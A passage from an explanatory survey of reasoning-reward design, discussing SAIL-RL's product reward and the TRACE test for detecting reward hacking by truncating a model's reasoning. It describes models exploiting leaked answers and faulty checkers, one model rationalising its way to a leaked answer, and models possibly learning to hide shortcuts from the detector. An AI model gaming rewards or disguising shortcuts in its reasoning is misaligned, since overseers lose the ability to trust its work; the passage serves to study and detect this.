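### Multiplying judged reasoning by the answer

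Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, use LLM judges to score the reasoning as a whole, and they make that score worthless without a right answer. Their vision-language model first decides whether a question needs reasoning, then reasons if necessary, and then answers. The reward is

R = 0.9 × (decision × thinking × answer) + 0.1 × format

The decision score is 1 if the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agrees about whether the question needs reasoning. The thinking score is the average of three yes-or-no checks: the logic is valid, the claims fit the image and known facts, and the answer follows from the reasoning. For a well-formatted output, the rewards are:

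| Rollout | Reward |
|---|---|
| Everything passes | 1.0 |
| Right answer, one thinking check fails | 0.7 |
| Right answer, two thinking checks fail | 0.4 |
| Right answer, wrong decision about whether to reason | 0.1 |
| Wrong answer, flawless reasoning | 0.1 |

A wrong decision or answer makes the product zero, but the thinking score reaches zero only if all three checks fail. Shu and colleagues therefore overstate when they call the product a logical AND gate that gives a reward only when everything is right. They also say that empty reasoning scores 0, but under the instructions for the factual check, any text passes if every claim in it has support. Placeholder reasoning like that in *Logic-RL* makes no claims, so it could pass this check and receive 0.4 with a right answer. The formula also doesn't specify the thinking score when the model rightly skips the reasoning.

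Multiplying the three scores worked better than averaging them. The table gives accuracy on a mathematics test and a logic test, both with images.

| Reward | MathVision | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Average of decision, thinking and answer | 46.1 | 60.7 |
| Product of decision, thinking and answer | 49.4 | 63.8 |

Rewarding the average worked slightly worse than ignoring the reasoning. This is unsurprising, because the average gives 0.67 to a wrong answer with approved reasoning and only 0.33 to a right answer that fails everything else. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they rewarded search agents for evidence.

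Scoring the model's decision whether to reason changed how often it did so. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, the model reasoned on 47.6% of questions without this reward and 7.5% with it, and accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.3%. On MathVision it reasoned on nearly every question. The judge's opinion about which questions need reasoning seems to have been good enough for tests this different, though it is based on the question and not on what the model finds difficult.

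All three thinking checks would also pass a valid argument that the model wrote after choosing its answer. Any check that examines only the reasoning has this weakness.

### Whether the written reasoning does any work

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) test this by cutting off the model's reasoning at several points and making it answer at once. TACO uses such early answers to calculate a reward, whereas Wang and colleagues use them to detect hacking. For maths, they sample five answers at each cut and average the rewards. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept.

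Suppose the reasoning is cut off at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn average rewards of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for a TRACE score of about 0.98. A model that works out the answer might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, for a score of about 0.28. A high score means most of the written reasoning wasn't needed to get the reward.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained models in environments with deliberate loopholes. In one, the correct answer appeared before each maths problem as if it were the problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. For programming tasks, either the prompt contained the solution or the checker accepted any program containing the word "else".

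One maths problem was to find the maximum number of carrots a horse could earn by jumping around a chessboard. The leaked answer, 0, was placed before the problem. The trained model calculated a net gain of 2 carrots, wrote that it needed to check whether such a path was possible, and concluded that the maximum was 0. It didn't change its answer this way without the leak. A bonus for visible self-correction might well have rewarded the change.

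To identify the true cases of hacking, Wang and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. A model that then failed had been relying on the leak. Where the checker was faulty, they rescored the answers with a correct checker. They then flagged a response as hacking if its TRACE score was above the average for the model before reinforcement learning. For comparison, they had a larger language model read the full reasoning and judge whether it was genuine.

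The scores here are F1, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flags that were correct. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with leaked maths answers, TRACE scored close to the maximum of 1.0, while the larger model levelled off at about 0.7. With leaked programming solutions, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. The programming prompt included instructions not to use the leaked solution and to disclose any use of it. TRACE also stayed above 0.8 on maths when only a quarter of the training problems had a leaked answer.

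These results are strong, but the loopholes were rather convenient for the method. Copying a number is much quicker than solving the problem, and the method measures that difference. When the leaked answer required a calculation, the model tended to write the calculation down, where an ordinary reader could spot it. Wang and colleagues accept that real loopholes are likely to be subtler. In one programming setting, the smallest model stopped writing any reasoning, so the method had nothing to cut.

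A high score also doesn't prove cheating. A model may know the answer to an easy question at once and then explain it at length, and a model that can guess from a few options will often earn the reward early. Wang and colleagues saw less reliance on written reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions and on knights-and-knaves puzzles, the kind used in *Logic-RL*. The threshold can also miss hacking when a model already exploits loopholes before training, because this raises the baseline.

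The test would be hard to use as a reward. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach models to hold back the shortcut until the end of their reasoning, so that cutting the reasoning short would always give a wrong answer. They haven't tried it, but the incentive to get early answers wrong is the same one that SCoRe's reward totals create for the first attempt.
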